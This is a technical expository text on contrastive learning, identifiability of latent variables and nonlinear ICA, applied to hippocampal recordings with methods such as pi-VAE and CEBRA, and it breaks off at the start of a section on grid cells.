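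Tschannen and colleagues tested these methods on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into a top and a bottom half of 392 pixels each and trained an encoder for each half. They then fitted a linear classifier to the representation of the top half and measured how often it classified the digit correctly. By default, they used a bilinear critic and batches of 128, and they averaged their results over 20 runs. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half is correct about 85% of the time, and neural networks trained with the labels reach about 94%. These scores are outdated as benchmark results, but the comparisons between encoders with equal information do not depend on how hard the benchmark is.

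The first encoders were RealNVP networks, each made of 30 coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged and uses that part to compute a shift for the rest. One can recompute the shift from the output and subtract it, so the network is invertible whatever its weights are. The true mutual information between the two representations therefore equals that between the two half-images throughout training. Training the encoders to maximize its exact value would not have changed them, because the gradient would have been zero.

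The InfoNCE estimate rose during training, and so did the accuracy of the linear classifier, which ended above the pixel baseline. A second estimator, known as NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, gave the same result. The true information was constant, so the estimates rose only because the gap between the lower bound and the true value shrank. Training produced invertible maps for which the bound was tighter, and a linear classifier also happened to work better on their outputs.

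Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same architecture to make the digit as hard as possible for a linear classifier to identify. The classifier learned to identify the digit from the representation, while the encoder learned to make the classifier's output uniform over the ten digits. The classifier took ten training steps for each step of the encoder. Because the encoder started close to the identity map, the accuracy of a separately trained classifier started at the pixel baseline. It then fell below that baseline, even though the encoder's output held exactly as much information about the digit as the pixels did. They show one run instead of 20, but one is enough to prove that such encoders exist.

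Their thought experiment makes the same point without any training. A lossless compression program, such as one that writes PNG files, preserves all the information in an image. But a linear classifier given the compressed bits would probably do worse than one given the pixels.

### Encoders that are free to lose information

RealNVP cannot discard information, so Tschannen and colleagues also tried a network that can be invertible but need not be. It had four hidden layers, each of which added its result to its own input, and it started close to the identity map. They added the same random vector to both halves of each image, so the halves shared the noise as well as the digit, and an encoder that lost part of the noise no longer preserved all their mutual information. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.3 for the pixels, and lowered the pixel baseline to about 84%.

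The starting point was already optimal for true mutual information, but training still moved away from it, and both the estimated mutual information and the accuracy rose. The encoder also became steadily harder to invert. The researchers measured this with the condition number of its Jacobian matrix, which is the ratio of the encoder's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. A high condition number means that the encoder nearly flattens some directions, so recovering them takes extreme numerical precision. They concluded that the encoders were strongly suppressing part of the noise. This suppression was useful, but it went against the stated justification for the objective, because true mutual information counts shared noise as much as a shared digit.

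### Critics and architectures

If better estimates of mutual information gave better features, a more powerful critic should help, because it can bring the lower bound closer to the truth. Tschannen and colleagues compared three:

| Critic | How it scores a pair | Result for the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | uᵀWv | Best, clearly above pixels |
| Separable | A small network transforms each representation, then a dot product | Clearly above pixels |
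| Joint network | One network reads both representations together | Barely above pixels |

The separable and joint critics had about 40,000 parameters each. With InfoNCE, all three critics gave estimates close to the ceiling, so the estimates barely differed. With NWJ, which has no such ceiling, the joint critic gave the highest estimate and the bilinear critic the lowest, the reverse of their ranking by usefulness.

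A likely reason is that a powerful critic can untangle a tangled representation, so untangling it in the encoder does little to raise the estimate. A bilinear critic can only form weighted sums of products, so to raise the estimate, the encoders must put what the two halves share into a form that weighted sums can use. A linear classifier needs much the same form. The restriction on the critic works like the restriction to linear projections in the search for visual filters, except that it applies after the encoder instead of before it.

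The architecture of the encoder mattered too. Tschannen and colleagues compared a fully connected network with 238,000 parameters and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, with 220,000. They trained both networks to reach the same estimated mutual information, first 2 nats and then 4, rather than to maximise it. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better accuracy at both values and with both estimators. Both networks reached about 94% when trained with labels, so the gap did not arise because the fully connected network was too weak for the task.

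These results fit an interpretation of InfoNCE as metric learning rather than as a way to estimate information. Metric learning trains networks to place matching items closer together than mismatched ones, and InfoNCE is equivalent to a metric-learning loss when both views use the same encoder and the critic is a dot product. Although a dot product is needlessly crude for estimating information, it is a natural measure of similarity, and it gives the feature space a geometry that mutual information lacks.

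Under this interpretation, the choice of mismatched examples is also part of the objective. InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information only when the pairs in a batch are independent. Tschannen and colleagues constructed two normal variables with a correlation of 0.2, which gives a true mutual information of 0.02 nats. They then made all pairs in a batch share one random component. Within a batch, only the remaining noise varies, and its correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 0.83 nats. Both estimators gave values above the true one. Speech recognition researchers had already violated the independence condition, with good results, by taking mismatched clips from the same speaker. The encoder cannot use the sound of the voice to find the true partner in such a batch, so it has to rely on other properties of the speech.

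Later work on classification with labels supports separating information from usefulness. In *On the Importance of Separation and Labelling on the Hypersphere*, Lindström, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026) assigned each class a fixed point on a sphere and trained networks to map images to the right point. Accuracy requires high mutual information between representation and class. With 100 equally likely classes, an error rate of 10% requires about 5 of the possible 6.6 bits. Exchanging the points of two classes leaves this information unchanged, yet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy improved in almost every setting when the network could learn which class belonged to which point. Randomly placed points often did as well as points with nearly the greatest possible separation. On the larger ImageNet collection, learning the assignment helped less in high-dimensional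 spaces, perhaps because there are so many possible assignments that training did not find a good one.

### Recovering the latent variables up to a rotation

Usefulness to a linear classifier does not make a feature space the true one. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) concluded that an encoder trained with InfoNCE recovers the latent variables that generated the images, up to a rotation or reflection, provided that the training pairs arise in a particular way.

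In their model, an unknown function g turns a latent vector z into an image. A true pair consists of the images from z and from a nearby vector z̃, while mismatched images come from independent latent vectors. One encoder f processes all of them, and the critic is the dot product of two representations divided by a constant τ, the temperature. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it does |
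|---|---|
| Different latent vectors give different images | Makes recovery possible at all |
| The latent vectors and the encoder's outputs both lie on a sphere | Fixes the overall shape of the feature space |
| The latent vectors are uniformly distributed on the sphere | Makes mismatched images a neutral background, equally dense everywhere |
| The partner z̃ has a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), the von Mises–Fisher distribution | Supplies a unit of distance that is the same at every point and in every direction |
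| The critic has the same form as that density | Stops the critic from compensating for a distorted representation |
| Mismatched images are unlimited, and a smooth, flexible encoder reaches the minimum of the loss | Removes errors due to sampling and training |

The proof has three steps. As the number of mismatched images grows, the loss approaches a cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model's distribution of partners fits the true one. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which requires the map from true to recovered latent vectors to preserve all dot products up to a constant factor. The only maps of a sphere that do this are rotations and reflections.

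Encoders that preserve the same information can still have different losses, as an example on a circle shows. Suppose z is an angle θ, and paired images typically lie 10° apart everywhere on the circle. Relabel the angle, in radians, as θ + ½ sin θ. This map is invertible, so the mutual information between the paired images does not change. But the map stretches the circle by a factor of 1.5 near θ = 0, where pairs are now typically 15° apart, and shrinks it by half near the opposite point, where they are 5° apart. A dot product with a single temperature cannot fit both spacings, so the loss rises. A flexible critic could learn to undo the distortion, which would make the losses equal again.

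The encoder therefore recovers the coordinates in which pairs spread evenly. If the angles and their partners had been spread evenly in the distorted coordinate instead, then by the same theorem the encoder would have recovered that one. For rendered images, the coordinates in which pairs spread evenly can be the ones the programmer varied. In neural recordings, the researcher has to decide what counts as a pair, such as two moments close together in time or, as in the method CEBRA, two moments with similar behaviour.

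Zimmermann and colleagues prove related results for latent variables in a convex region, such as a box, with a distance in place of the dot product. In general, they recover the latent variables up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift. The ambiguity narrows if the spread of partners depends on a non-Euclidean distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences along each axis. If a step of length 1 along one axis is rotated by 45°, its Euclidean length is still 1, but its length in absolute differences becomes about 1.41. Such rotations no longer preserve distance, and only the order, sign and scale of the variables remain undetermined.

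### From simulated pairs to real ones

To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues passed ten latent variables through a random invertible network and trained an encoder on the output. A linear map from the recovered variables explained 99.4% of the variance of the true ones, compared with 67% from the raw observations and 99.7% from an encoder trained directly on the true variables. The score stayed above 98% in all their tests with the wrong distribution of latent vectors or of partners, but it fell sharply when the latent vectors as a whole were more tightly clustered than partners are around each other, because true pairs then look like mismatched ones.

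They also rendered 250,000 images of an object whose position, rotation, colour and lighting depended on ten known variables. The table gives the variance that a linear map explains and the average correlation between individual recovered variables and the true ones.

| How partners arise | Space of the encoder's output | Variance explained | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise on the latent variables | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
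| Normal noise on the latent variables | Unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Normal noise on the latent variables | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The first two rows differ only in the shape of the output space. Both encoders found the right variables up to a linear map. In the unbounded space, where the normal distribution looks the same after a rotation, the individual variables remained mixed. The box-shaped space fixed the axes, probably because a rotated box generally does not fit inside the original one. The last row is closest to everyday practice, in which researchers create pairs by augmentation (cropping, recolouring or blurring a single image). There the encoder recovered less than half of the variance.

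Later work has revised the assumption that pairs vary equally in all directions. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that a severe crop changes some latent variables drastically, a blur changes others moderately, and neither usually changes what the object is. They let each latent variable vary by a different amount and have the critic learn a matching weight for each. They prove that the resulting loss, AnInfoNCE, recovers the latent variables up to rotations that mix only variables with equal weights. Unequal variation therefore leaves less ambiguity than the equal variation assumed by the older theorem, provided the critic learns these weights.

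On photographs, the new loss recovered more of the information that InfoNCE lost, but linear classification became less accurate. A reader of the 2021 theorem might expect the opposite. If the task is to name the object, variables such as position and lighting are a distraction, and an encoder that loses them can be more useful than one that recovers everything.

Other theorists accept this loss. They divide the latent variables into content, which is identical in both views, and style, which changes. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a version in which style may depend on content, though the researcher must know the number of content variables. The encoder is guaranteed to isolate the content as a block. As *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) notes, this does not identify the individual factors within the block, so the choice of coordinates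 there is open again.

Sampled pairs that are not diverse enough can also undermine the theorem. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that, with such pairs, a map that distorts the latent space can achieve a lower loss than any rotation. Better training would then lead away from the true variables, although a corrected form of InfoNCE can fix this. In *Understanding InfoNCE*, Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025) also trace the outcome to the pairs. They calculate that, for a given number of examples, training drives the model's probability that two views have the same source towards a constant that depends only on the data and the augmentations.

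### Correlation as the tie-breaker

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, needs only true pairs, whereas InfoNCE also needs mismatched ones. CCA finds weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. Its nonlinear version replaces the weighted sums with encoders.

Correlation can distinguish between features that have equal mutual information. Suppose the two views contain standard normal variables z and z′ with a correlation of 0.9. The cubes z³ and z′³ share as much information as z and z′ do, 1.2 bits, but their correlation is only 0.83. By a classical result for normal variables, no functions of z and z′ correlate more strongly than z and z′ themselves, so maximising the correlation recovers z up to scale, sign and a constant shift.

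Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, extend this argument to several latent variables. They prove that the encoder recovers the latent variables up to an affine map if the latent variables of the two views are jointly normal, the encoder has as many outputs as there are latent variables, and two further conditions hold. One is whitening, which forces the encoder's outputs to be uncorrelated and have variance 1. Without it, the second output could copy the first.

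The other condition is that the weakest correlation between the views exceeds the square of the strongest. Suppose one latent variable has a correlation of 0.9 between the views and another has 0.7. The square of the first variable has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, which is higher than the second variable's 0.7. An encoder with two outputs would then return the first variable and its square, and miss the second variable. If the second correlation were 0.85, the encoder would recover both variables.

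In simulations with ten latent variables, a network that maximises correlation under exact whitening recovered 99.4% of their variance. Barlow Twins, a method that only encourages its outputs to be uncorrelated, recovered 79%. On the rendered images, with seven latent variables, the scores were about 98% and 85%. Recovery failed for at least one direction when the condition on the correlations did not hold, and it got worse with 30 or 40 latent variables. With a fixed data set, recovering more than 90% of the variance took roughly 400,000 samples.

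Han and colleagues also prove versions of their guarantee for several other families of distributions, including the Poisson and gamma. However, their guarantee does not cover latent variables on a sphere or in a bounded region, the cases Zimmermann and colleagues treat. To apply either guarantee to a neural recording, a researcher must therefore already know something about the range and distribution of the unobserved latent variables.

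## Position in the rat hippocampus: using independence and behavioural labels

A researcher who doesn't know the range or distribution of the latent variables can still require them to be independent of each other. The rat hippocampus is a good place to try this. Many neurons there, called place cells, fire only at particular places as the rat runs along a track. The joint activity of a hundred such cells probably reflects a few variables, such as the rat's position, its running direction and the phase of a brain rhythm. If these variables are independent and a proposed feature space mixes them, its coordinates should depend on each other, which would reveal the mixing.

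The independence requirement concerns the mutual information between latent variables, not the information they share with the recording. An invertible mixture of z₁ and z₂ leaves I(z;r) unchanged but can raise I(z₁;z₂) above zero, so independence can rank feature spaces with the same I(z;r). It cannot fix the scale along an axis, because replacing z₁ with its cube keeps I(z₁;z₂) at zero. At best, it could narrow the choice to feature spaces that differ only in the order of their axes and a separate relabelling of each axis.

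### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard method for finding such variables. In linear ICA, each recorded channel is a weighted sum of hidden sources, x = As, and the method estimates the matrix that undoes the mixing. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this recovers the sources up to their order and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian, or normally distributed (condition as stated in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, 2022).

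Suppose two independent sources are each uniform between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° turns it into a diamond, and the new coordinates are dependent because when one is at its maximum of √2, the other must be 0. Two independent normal sources with equal variance instead form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so a test of independence cannot identify the original axes.

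Darmois and Skitovich proved the general result behind this example in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent sources are independent of each other, then every source with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. So when the sources are not Gaussian, a linear unmixing that still blends them gives dependent outputs. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) derives the theorem by comparing two models of the same data, as a proof of identifiability must.

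### Percentiles that are always independent

Place cells do not add up latent variables. A cell's firing rate rises as the rat enters its preferred place and falls as the rat leaves, so the mixing is nonlinear, and independence is then far too easy to achieve. In 1952 Darmois gave a recipe that makes any two recorded channels independent:

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The first output, y₁, is the percentile of x₁ among all its values. The second, y₂, is the percentile of x₂ among its values at the moments when the first channel had the value x₁. Percentiles are uniformly distributed whatever the original distribution, so y₂ has the same distribution for every x₁ and is independent of x₁.

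For example, let the sources s₁ and s₂ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the channels be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁. When x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is uniform between 0 and x₁, and the recipe gives

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2, y₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂).

A similar formula covers larger values of x₁. The outputs y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform, like the sources, and one can compute the sources from them. Yet each output depends on both sources. The mixing in this example is linear, so linear ICA would have found s₁ and s₂, but a method that allows nonlinear maps could return y₁ and y₂ instead.

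If we start with channel x₂ instead, the recipe returns the true sources, because x₂ happens to be a source. The data don't determine which channel to start with. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, by independence alone, any observed variable could count as an independent component. In the hippocampus, the firing rate of any single neuron would then be a candidate latent variable.

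Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen extended the recipe to any number of channels in 1999. As *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes it, each new channel is converted to its percentile given all the earlier outputs, much as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the outputs are independent even if the sources were not. Finding independent components is therefore not evidence that independent sources exist. Assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian no longer helps either, because one can reshape each output to have any distribution, including that of the original source, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023).

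### The rotation trick

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) describes another way to build false sources, which starts from the true ones and works for any set of independent variables. The method converts each variable to its percentile, and then to the value of a standard normal variable at that percentile. Rotating the converted variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Reversing the two conversions after the rotation therefore gives new variables that have exactly the original distribution but are mixtures of the original variables.

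The table applies both constructions, with a rotation of 45°, to two moments that differ only in s₂.

| Description | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| True sources | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.30) |
| Darmois percentiles, starting with x₁ | (0.32, 0.25) | (0.13, 0.40) |
| Rotation trick | (0.22, 0.34) | (0.41, 0.17) |

All three descriptions have independent, uniform coordinates and carry the same information about the recording, but only the first shows that a single variable changed. The rotation angle can also vary with distance from the centre, which swirls the cloud without changing its distribution, so there is a false solution for each way the angle can vary.

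### 12,600 networks

Machine-learning researchers nevertheless spent several years trying to separate the factors behind images by encouraging independence. They usually used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over latent variables, and the decoder turns latent values back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latent distributions that differ from a fixed prior, usually a set of independent standard normal variables.

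Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used the rotation trick to prove that this cannot work in general. For any two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution and make every new variable depend on every old one. A method that uses only the images cannot distinguish the old variables from the new ones, and if it recovers one set cleanly, it mixes up the other.

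The theorem covers all conceivable data, but real images might have structure that steers networks towards the right variables. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained six variants of the VAE, each with a different penalty meant to promote independence or separation. They used six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 networks. The images were mostly synthetic, so the true factors, such as an object's shape and position, were known. They used six scores to measure how closely each latent coordinate matched a single factor. One of them, the mutual information gap, is the difference between a factor's highest and second-highest mutual information with any coordinate, divided by the factor's entropy. Mixing the coordinates changes this score, but computing it requires the true factors.

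On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. None of the quantities available without the true factors, such as the reconstruction error, reliably identified the good runs. Settings that did well on one data set beat or equalled a random choice on another only 59% of the time, or 55% if the score changed as well.

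The penalties reduced the correlations between latent values sampled from the encoder's distributions. But researchers normally use the means of those distributions as features, and in most variants the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. The study fixed its range of settings in advance, so some variants might have done better with more tuning, but that tuning would have required the labels that the methods were meant to do without.

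What repeated runs do have in common is much of their information. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, measure the similarity of two latent spaces U and V by

I(U;V) / √( I(U;U′) I(V;V′) ),

where U′ and V′ are second, independent draws from the same encoders. An invertible relabelling of either space leaves this ratio unchanged. By this measure, the full latent spaces of different runs had consistent content across data sets and methods, although it varied during training. Some fragments of information also recurred in single coordinates, so the training methods do have preferences among axes. The independence requirement does not explain those preferences.

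### Letting the latent distribution change with a label

Nonlinear ICA became workable with the addition of another observed variable, u, such as the time, a class label or, for a rat on a track, the animal's position. The latent variables must be independent at each value of u, and their distribution must change with u. Because the distribution changes, a false solution that preserves it at one value of u will generally fail to do so at another.

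Khemakhem and colleagues give an example with two normal latent variables, both with mean 0 and with variances u and u². At u = 1 both variances are 1, so rotating the variables does not change their joint distribution. At u = 4 the variances are 4 and 16. After a rotation by 45°, each new variable has variance 10 and their covariance is −6, which gives a correlation of −0.6 and mutual information of 0.32 bits. The rotated pair is not a valid solution because it is independent at u = 1 but not at u = 4.

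Two values of u are enough to detect a rotation but not every nonlinear map. The ratio of the two probability densities is constant along certain ellipses, and a map can move points along each ellipse while preserving both distributions. A third value of u, with different ellipses, rules out such a map.

The theorem behind their method, the identifiable VAE, generalises the example. It assumes that the data are x = f(z) + noise and that, given u, each latent variable has a density of the form

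p(zᵢ|u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u) × exp[ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) ].

The functions Tᵢⱼ are the k statistics through which the label affects the density. For a normal variable whose mean and variance both change with the label, k = 2 and the statistics are z and z². The coefficients λ can depend on u in any way, and Z makes the density integrate to 1.

| Condition | Meaning for a recording |
|---|---|
| The latent variables are independent given u | Knowing the position removes any dependence between them |
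| f sends different latent values to different outputs | No two latent states produce the same firing rates |
| The noise is added independently, and its characteristic function is almost never zero | The noise blurs the distribution of the rates but does not erase it |
| The statistics are smooth enough and not redundant | Each one records a different kind of change |
| At nk + 1 values of u, the coefficients λ differ in nk linearly independent directions | Two latent variables with changing means and variances need five suitable positions |

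If two models satisfy these conditions and give the same distribution of data at every u, their latent variables obey T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector. The proof first removes the noise, then compares the density of the data at two labels, u₀ and u₁. In the logarithm of the ratio, the Jacobian determinant of f and the factor Q cancel because neither depends on u:

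log [ p(x|u₁)/p(x|u₀) ] = Σ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) [ λᵢⱼ(u₁) − λᵢⱼ(u₀) ] + constant.

The data determine the left side for every x. With enough labels, these equations determine all the statistics T up to a linear map. The Jacobian cancels here for the same reason that it cancels in mutual information. But mutual information averages the log ratio into a single number, while the theorem uses its values at every point as coordinates. In effect, the recovered coordinates describe how much more likely a pattern of activity is at one label than at another.

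Under mild smoothness conditions, the matrix A reduces to a permutation when k is at least 2, and also when k = 1 if the statistic both rises and falls, as z² does. Only the order of the variables and a relabelling of each axis then remain undetermined. However, if the latent variables are normal and only their means change with the label, the cloud they form stays round at every label. Rotating it only moves its centre, so a rotated model fits equally well.

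In simulations with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, using the segment number as u, the identifiable VAE recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones exceeded 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two of its variants failed to recover the true variables. Khemakhem and colleagues also show that, without noise, maximising the likelihood minimises the total correlation of the latent variables given u, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are independent. The method therefore still uses independence as its criterion, but requires it at every label.

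### One rat, 120 neurons and two bands

Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, adapted this method to spike counts by replacing the additive noise with Poisson noise. They analysed a public recording of 120 neurons in area CA1 of a rat's hippocampus, made while the rat ran back and forth on a 1.6-metre track with a reward at each end. They counted spikes in 25-millisecond bins and used 68 of the 84 laps for training, 8 for validation and 8 for testing. The labels were position and running direction, and the model had two latent variables.

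The pi-VAE placed the activity in two roughly parallel bands, one for each running direction. Position varied along the second latent axis, and places close together on the track were also close in the latent space. An ordinary VAE produced a tangle in which latent distance did not match distance on the track. Yet the average log-likelihood of the test data was −17.7 for the pi-VAE and −17.9 for the VAE, a statistically reliable difference but a small one given how different the two latent spaces were. Tuning curves alone gave −18.2. When Zhou and Wei decoded position from the test data, the median error was 12 cm with the pi-VAE and 15 cm with tuning curves.

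The first latent axis provides evidence that does not come from the labels, which did not include the theta rhythm. Activity fluctuated along this axis at about 10 cycles per second, the same frequency as the theta rhythm that electrodes recorded in the same hippocampus. Theta rhythms in rats average closer to 8 cycles per second, so the match to this particular animal is informative.

But some of the neatness of the bands comes from the labels. To place a moment in the latent space, the pi-VAE combines an estimate from the spikes with the latent distribution expected at the rat's known position. If both are normal distributions, the combined estimate is a weighted average of their means, with more weight on the narrower distribution. If the estimate from the spikes has three times the variance of the distribution expected at that position, the latter gets 75% of the weight. Zhou and Wei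 repeated the analysis without the label at this stage and found a similar but more diffuse structure, though the labels had still shaped the model during training.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it looked in 2020. The proof for the pi-VAE reduces each spike count to zero or one and relies on an earlier proof for binary data by Khemakhem and colleagues, who have since withdrawn it after finding an error. The conclusion can probably still be proved for Poisson counts, because their full distribution determines the distribution of the underlying firing rates, as the noise-removal step requires. Reducing the counts to zeros and ones discards much of that detail. Zhou and Wei also caution that real recordings may violate the assumptions and that identifiability is hard to assess without ground truth.

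### Agreement between rats

*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) introduces a different method, CEBRA, which trains an encoder with InfoNCE and has no decoder. Two moments form a true pair if their behavioural labels are similar, for example because the rat was at nearly the same place and running in the same direction. Without labels, the method pairs moments that are close in time.

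They used recordings from several rats on the same kind of track, and compared CEBRA with t-SNE and UMAP, two standard methods for plotting high-dimensional data, and with a version of pi-VAE that they had improved by giving it several time bins at once as input. To measure consistency, they fitted a linear map from one rat's embedding to another's and calculated how much variance it explained. CEBRA with behavioural labels was significantly more consistent across rats than the improved pi-VAE, whether or not the pi-VAE received labels at test time. CEBRA also varied less between repeated runs on the same data. Because the embeddings are compared after a linear map, a high score means that they agree up to stretching, shearing and rotation.

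The embedding formed a loop, with one side for each running direction. In a topological analysis, the loop had one connected piece with one hole, whether the pairs came from behaviour or from time. With position and direction as labels, a nearest-neighbour decoder located the rat with a median error of 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm for shuffled labels. Always guessing the middle of a 1.6-metre track would give a median error of about 40 cm if the rat were equally likely to be anywhere.

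Comparing 5.8 cm with Zhou and Wei's 12 cm is not quite fair, because CEBRA's encoder takes several time bins as input and this embedding had 32 dimensions instead of two. But CEBRA also decoded position significantly better than the improved pi-VAE. A smaller error means an embedding loses less of the spikes' information about position or arranges it in a way the decoder can use more easily.

### What the labels decide

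Embeddings could be consistent between rats because every encoder received the same kind of labels, even if the method had not found the hippocampus's own coordinates. If the encoders only decoded position and direction and placed the result on a standard loop, the embeddings of different rats would agree almost perfectly but contain nothing else about hippocampal activity. High consistency therefore shows that the method is stable, but not whether the stable result comes from the neurons or from the labels.

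Schneider and colleagues found that the embedding depends on the labels used to train it. From the same neural activity, they trained separate embeddings with position alone, direction alone, both together and shuffled versions of each. Position and direction together gave the lowest loss, which the researchers treat as a measure of how good the labels are. Part of this advantage arises because finer labels raise the limit on how much information two paired moments can share. When direction alone determines the pairs, that limit is 1 bit, because direction has only two values. The loss is therefore lower for labels about which the neurons carry a lot of information and, as before, it is tied when two labels are relabellings of each other.

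Suppose we replace the position p, in metres, with q = p²/1.6. The track still runs from 0 to 1.6, and each place still has its own label. When two labels differ by 5 cm, the rat's actual positions are about 10 cm apart near the 40 cm mark, but only 2.5 cm apart at the far end. An InfoNCE encoder tends to recover the coordinate in which true pairs are evenly spread. If pairs are chosen by how close their labels are, the embedding will stretch the far end of the track relative to the start. Shuffling q would ruin the decoding just as shuffling p does, so the shuffled control confirms that the neurons carry information about position but cannot distinguish metres from any other scale.

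The identifiable VAE is less sensitive to the units of the label. Since λ can be any function of u, replacing p with q gives the same set of latent distributions. In practice, the pi-VAE uses a small, smooth network for λ, and this may still bias the latent space towards following the label's scale.

Changing what the labels record can change which variables the model recovers, even when every condition of the theorem holds. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables. One observer records, with some errors, whether z₁ is near zero and whether z₂ is near zero. Another records the same two facts about the rotated variables (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. If the chance of an error varies smoothly, both sets of labels satisfy the theorem. An identifiable VAE correctly recovers z₁ and z₂ when trained with the first set, and the rotated pair when trained with the second. The neural activity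 is the same in both cases, and it has the same mutual information with either pair.

The loop that CEBRA finds from time alone is better evidence than the one it finds from position, because the training uses no behavioural labels. But the two are not independent tests, because moments that are close in time are also close in space. A rat running at half a metre per second moves only 5 cm in a tenth of a second. A stronger check is to look for something absent from the labels, such as the theta rhythm in the pi-VAE, or to let the animal behave in ways that separate the candidate variables.

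Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2025) point out in *BRAID* that a model trained to predict behaviour from both neural activity and sensory input can also learn features that it predicts from the sensory input alone. These features improve the decoding of behaviour, but the recorded neurons need not encode them. Their method first estimates behaviour from neural activity alone and trains the shared latent variables on that estimate, so anything specific to behaviour goes into a separate set of variables. They list CEBRA among the methods that lack this separation. CEBRA's encoder receives only neural activity, so its output is always a function of the recording, but the labels still determine which function it learns.

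### When the assumptions hold only roughly

The conditions of the identifiability theorems rarely hold exactly. For instance, a rat's running speed and the frequency of its theta rhythm may rise together at a given position, in which case these two latent variables are not independent given the label. More flexible latent distributions would fit such data better, but they require more labels. With two latent variables, increasing the number of statistics for each from 2 to 50 raises the minimum from 5 positions to 101, and the neurons' responses at all of them must differ in the ways the theorems require.

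Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond*, relax the assumption about noise by letting it depend on the latent variables, as it might in neurons whose variability changes with firing rate, and enter in any way. They assume instead that the recorded channels divide into three groups that are independent of each other once the latent variables are known, and that the groups are informative enough. The data then determine the latent variables up to an arbitrary invertible function, the same ambiguity that mutual information leaves. To narrow this to permutations and separate relabellings of each axis, they again need either a label with at least 2n + 1 suitable values for n latent variables, or a pattern of connections in which different latent variables affect different channels. Three groups of place cells could meet the independence condition if all their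 shared variability came from the latent variables, but any direct connections between the groups would violate it.

A correct theorem can still give little practical guidance. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) examines guarantees that restrict the mixing function to a class such as the polynomials or the piecewise linear functions. These functions can approximate any continuous mixing arbitrarily closely, including one that corresponds to a false solution. A tiny departure from the assumptions can therefore make the true and false latent variables practically impossible to tell apart.

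Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrated this with two normal latent variables and a piecewise linear mixing that approximated a swirl, so the data looked almost like the unmixed variables. In theory, the latent variables were identifiable up to a linear map. They started a VAE at the correct solution, with the true mixing as its decoder and the inverse as its encoder. Training moved it from there to a simple rotation of the data, because the VAE's bias towards simple maps outweighed the faint signal for the true one.

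Other assumptions are useful even when they hold only approximately. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the mixing nearly preserves small distances and the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, one can recover the variables without labels, up to their order and sign, with a small error. For a rat on a track, with position in metres as one of the latent variables, the condition on distances would mean that each centimetre of travel changes the population's firing rates by about the same amount. Researchers can check this from the tuning curves.

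## Grid cells and the torus: what equivalent feature spaces share

Labels and independence can help a researcher choose one feature space from a class of equivalent ones, but a researcher can also ask what all the members of the class share. If a relabelling and its inverse are both continuous, nearby points stay nearby in both directions. The relabelling can change distances, angles and axes, but it preserves topological properties, including the number of dimensions, the number of separate pieces, and the holes. For example, it can turn a circle into an ellipse or a long wavy loop, but it cannot cut the circle open or fill it in.

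### Two coordinates in one number

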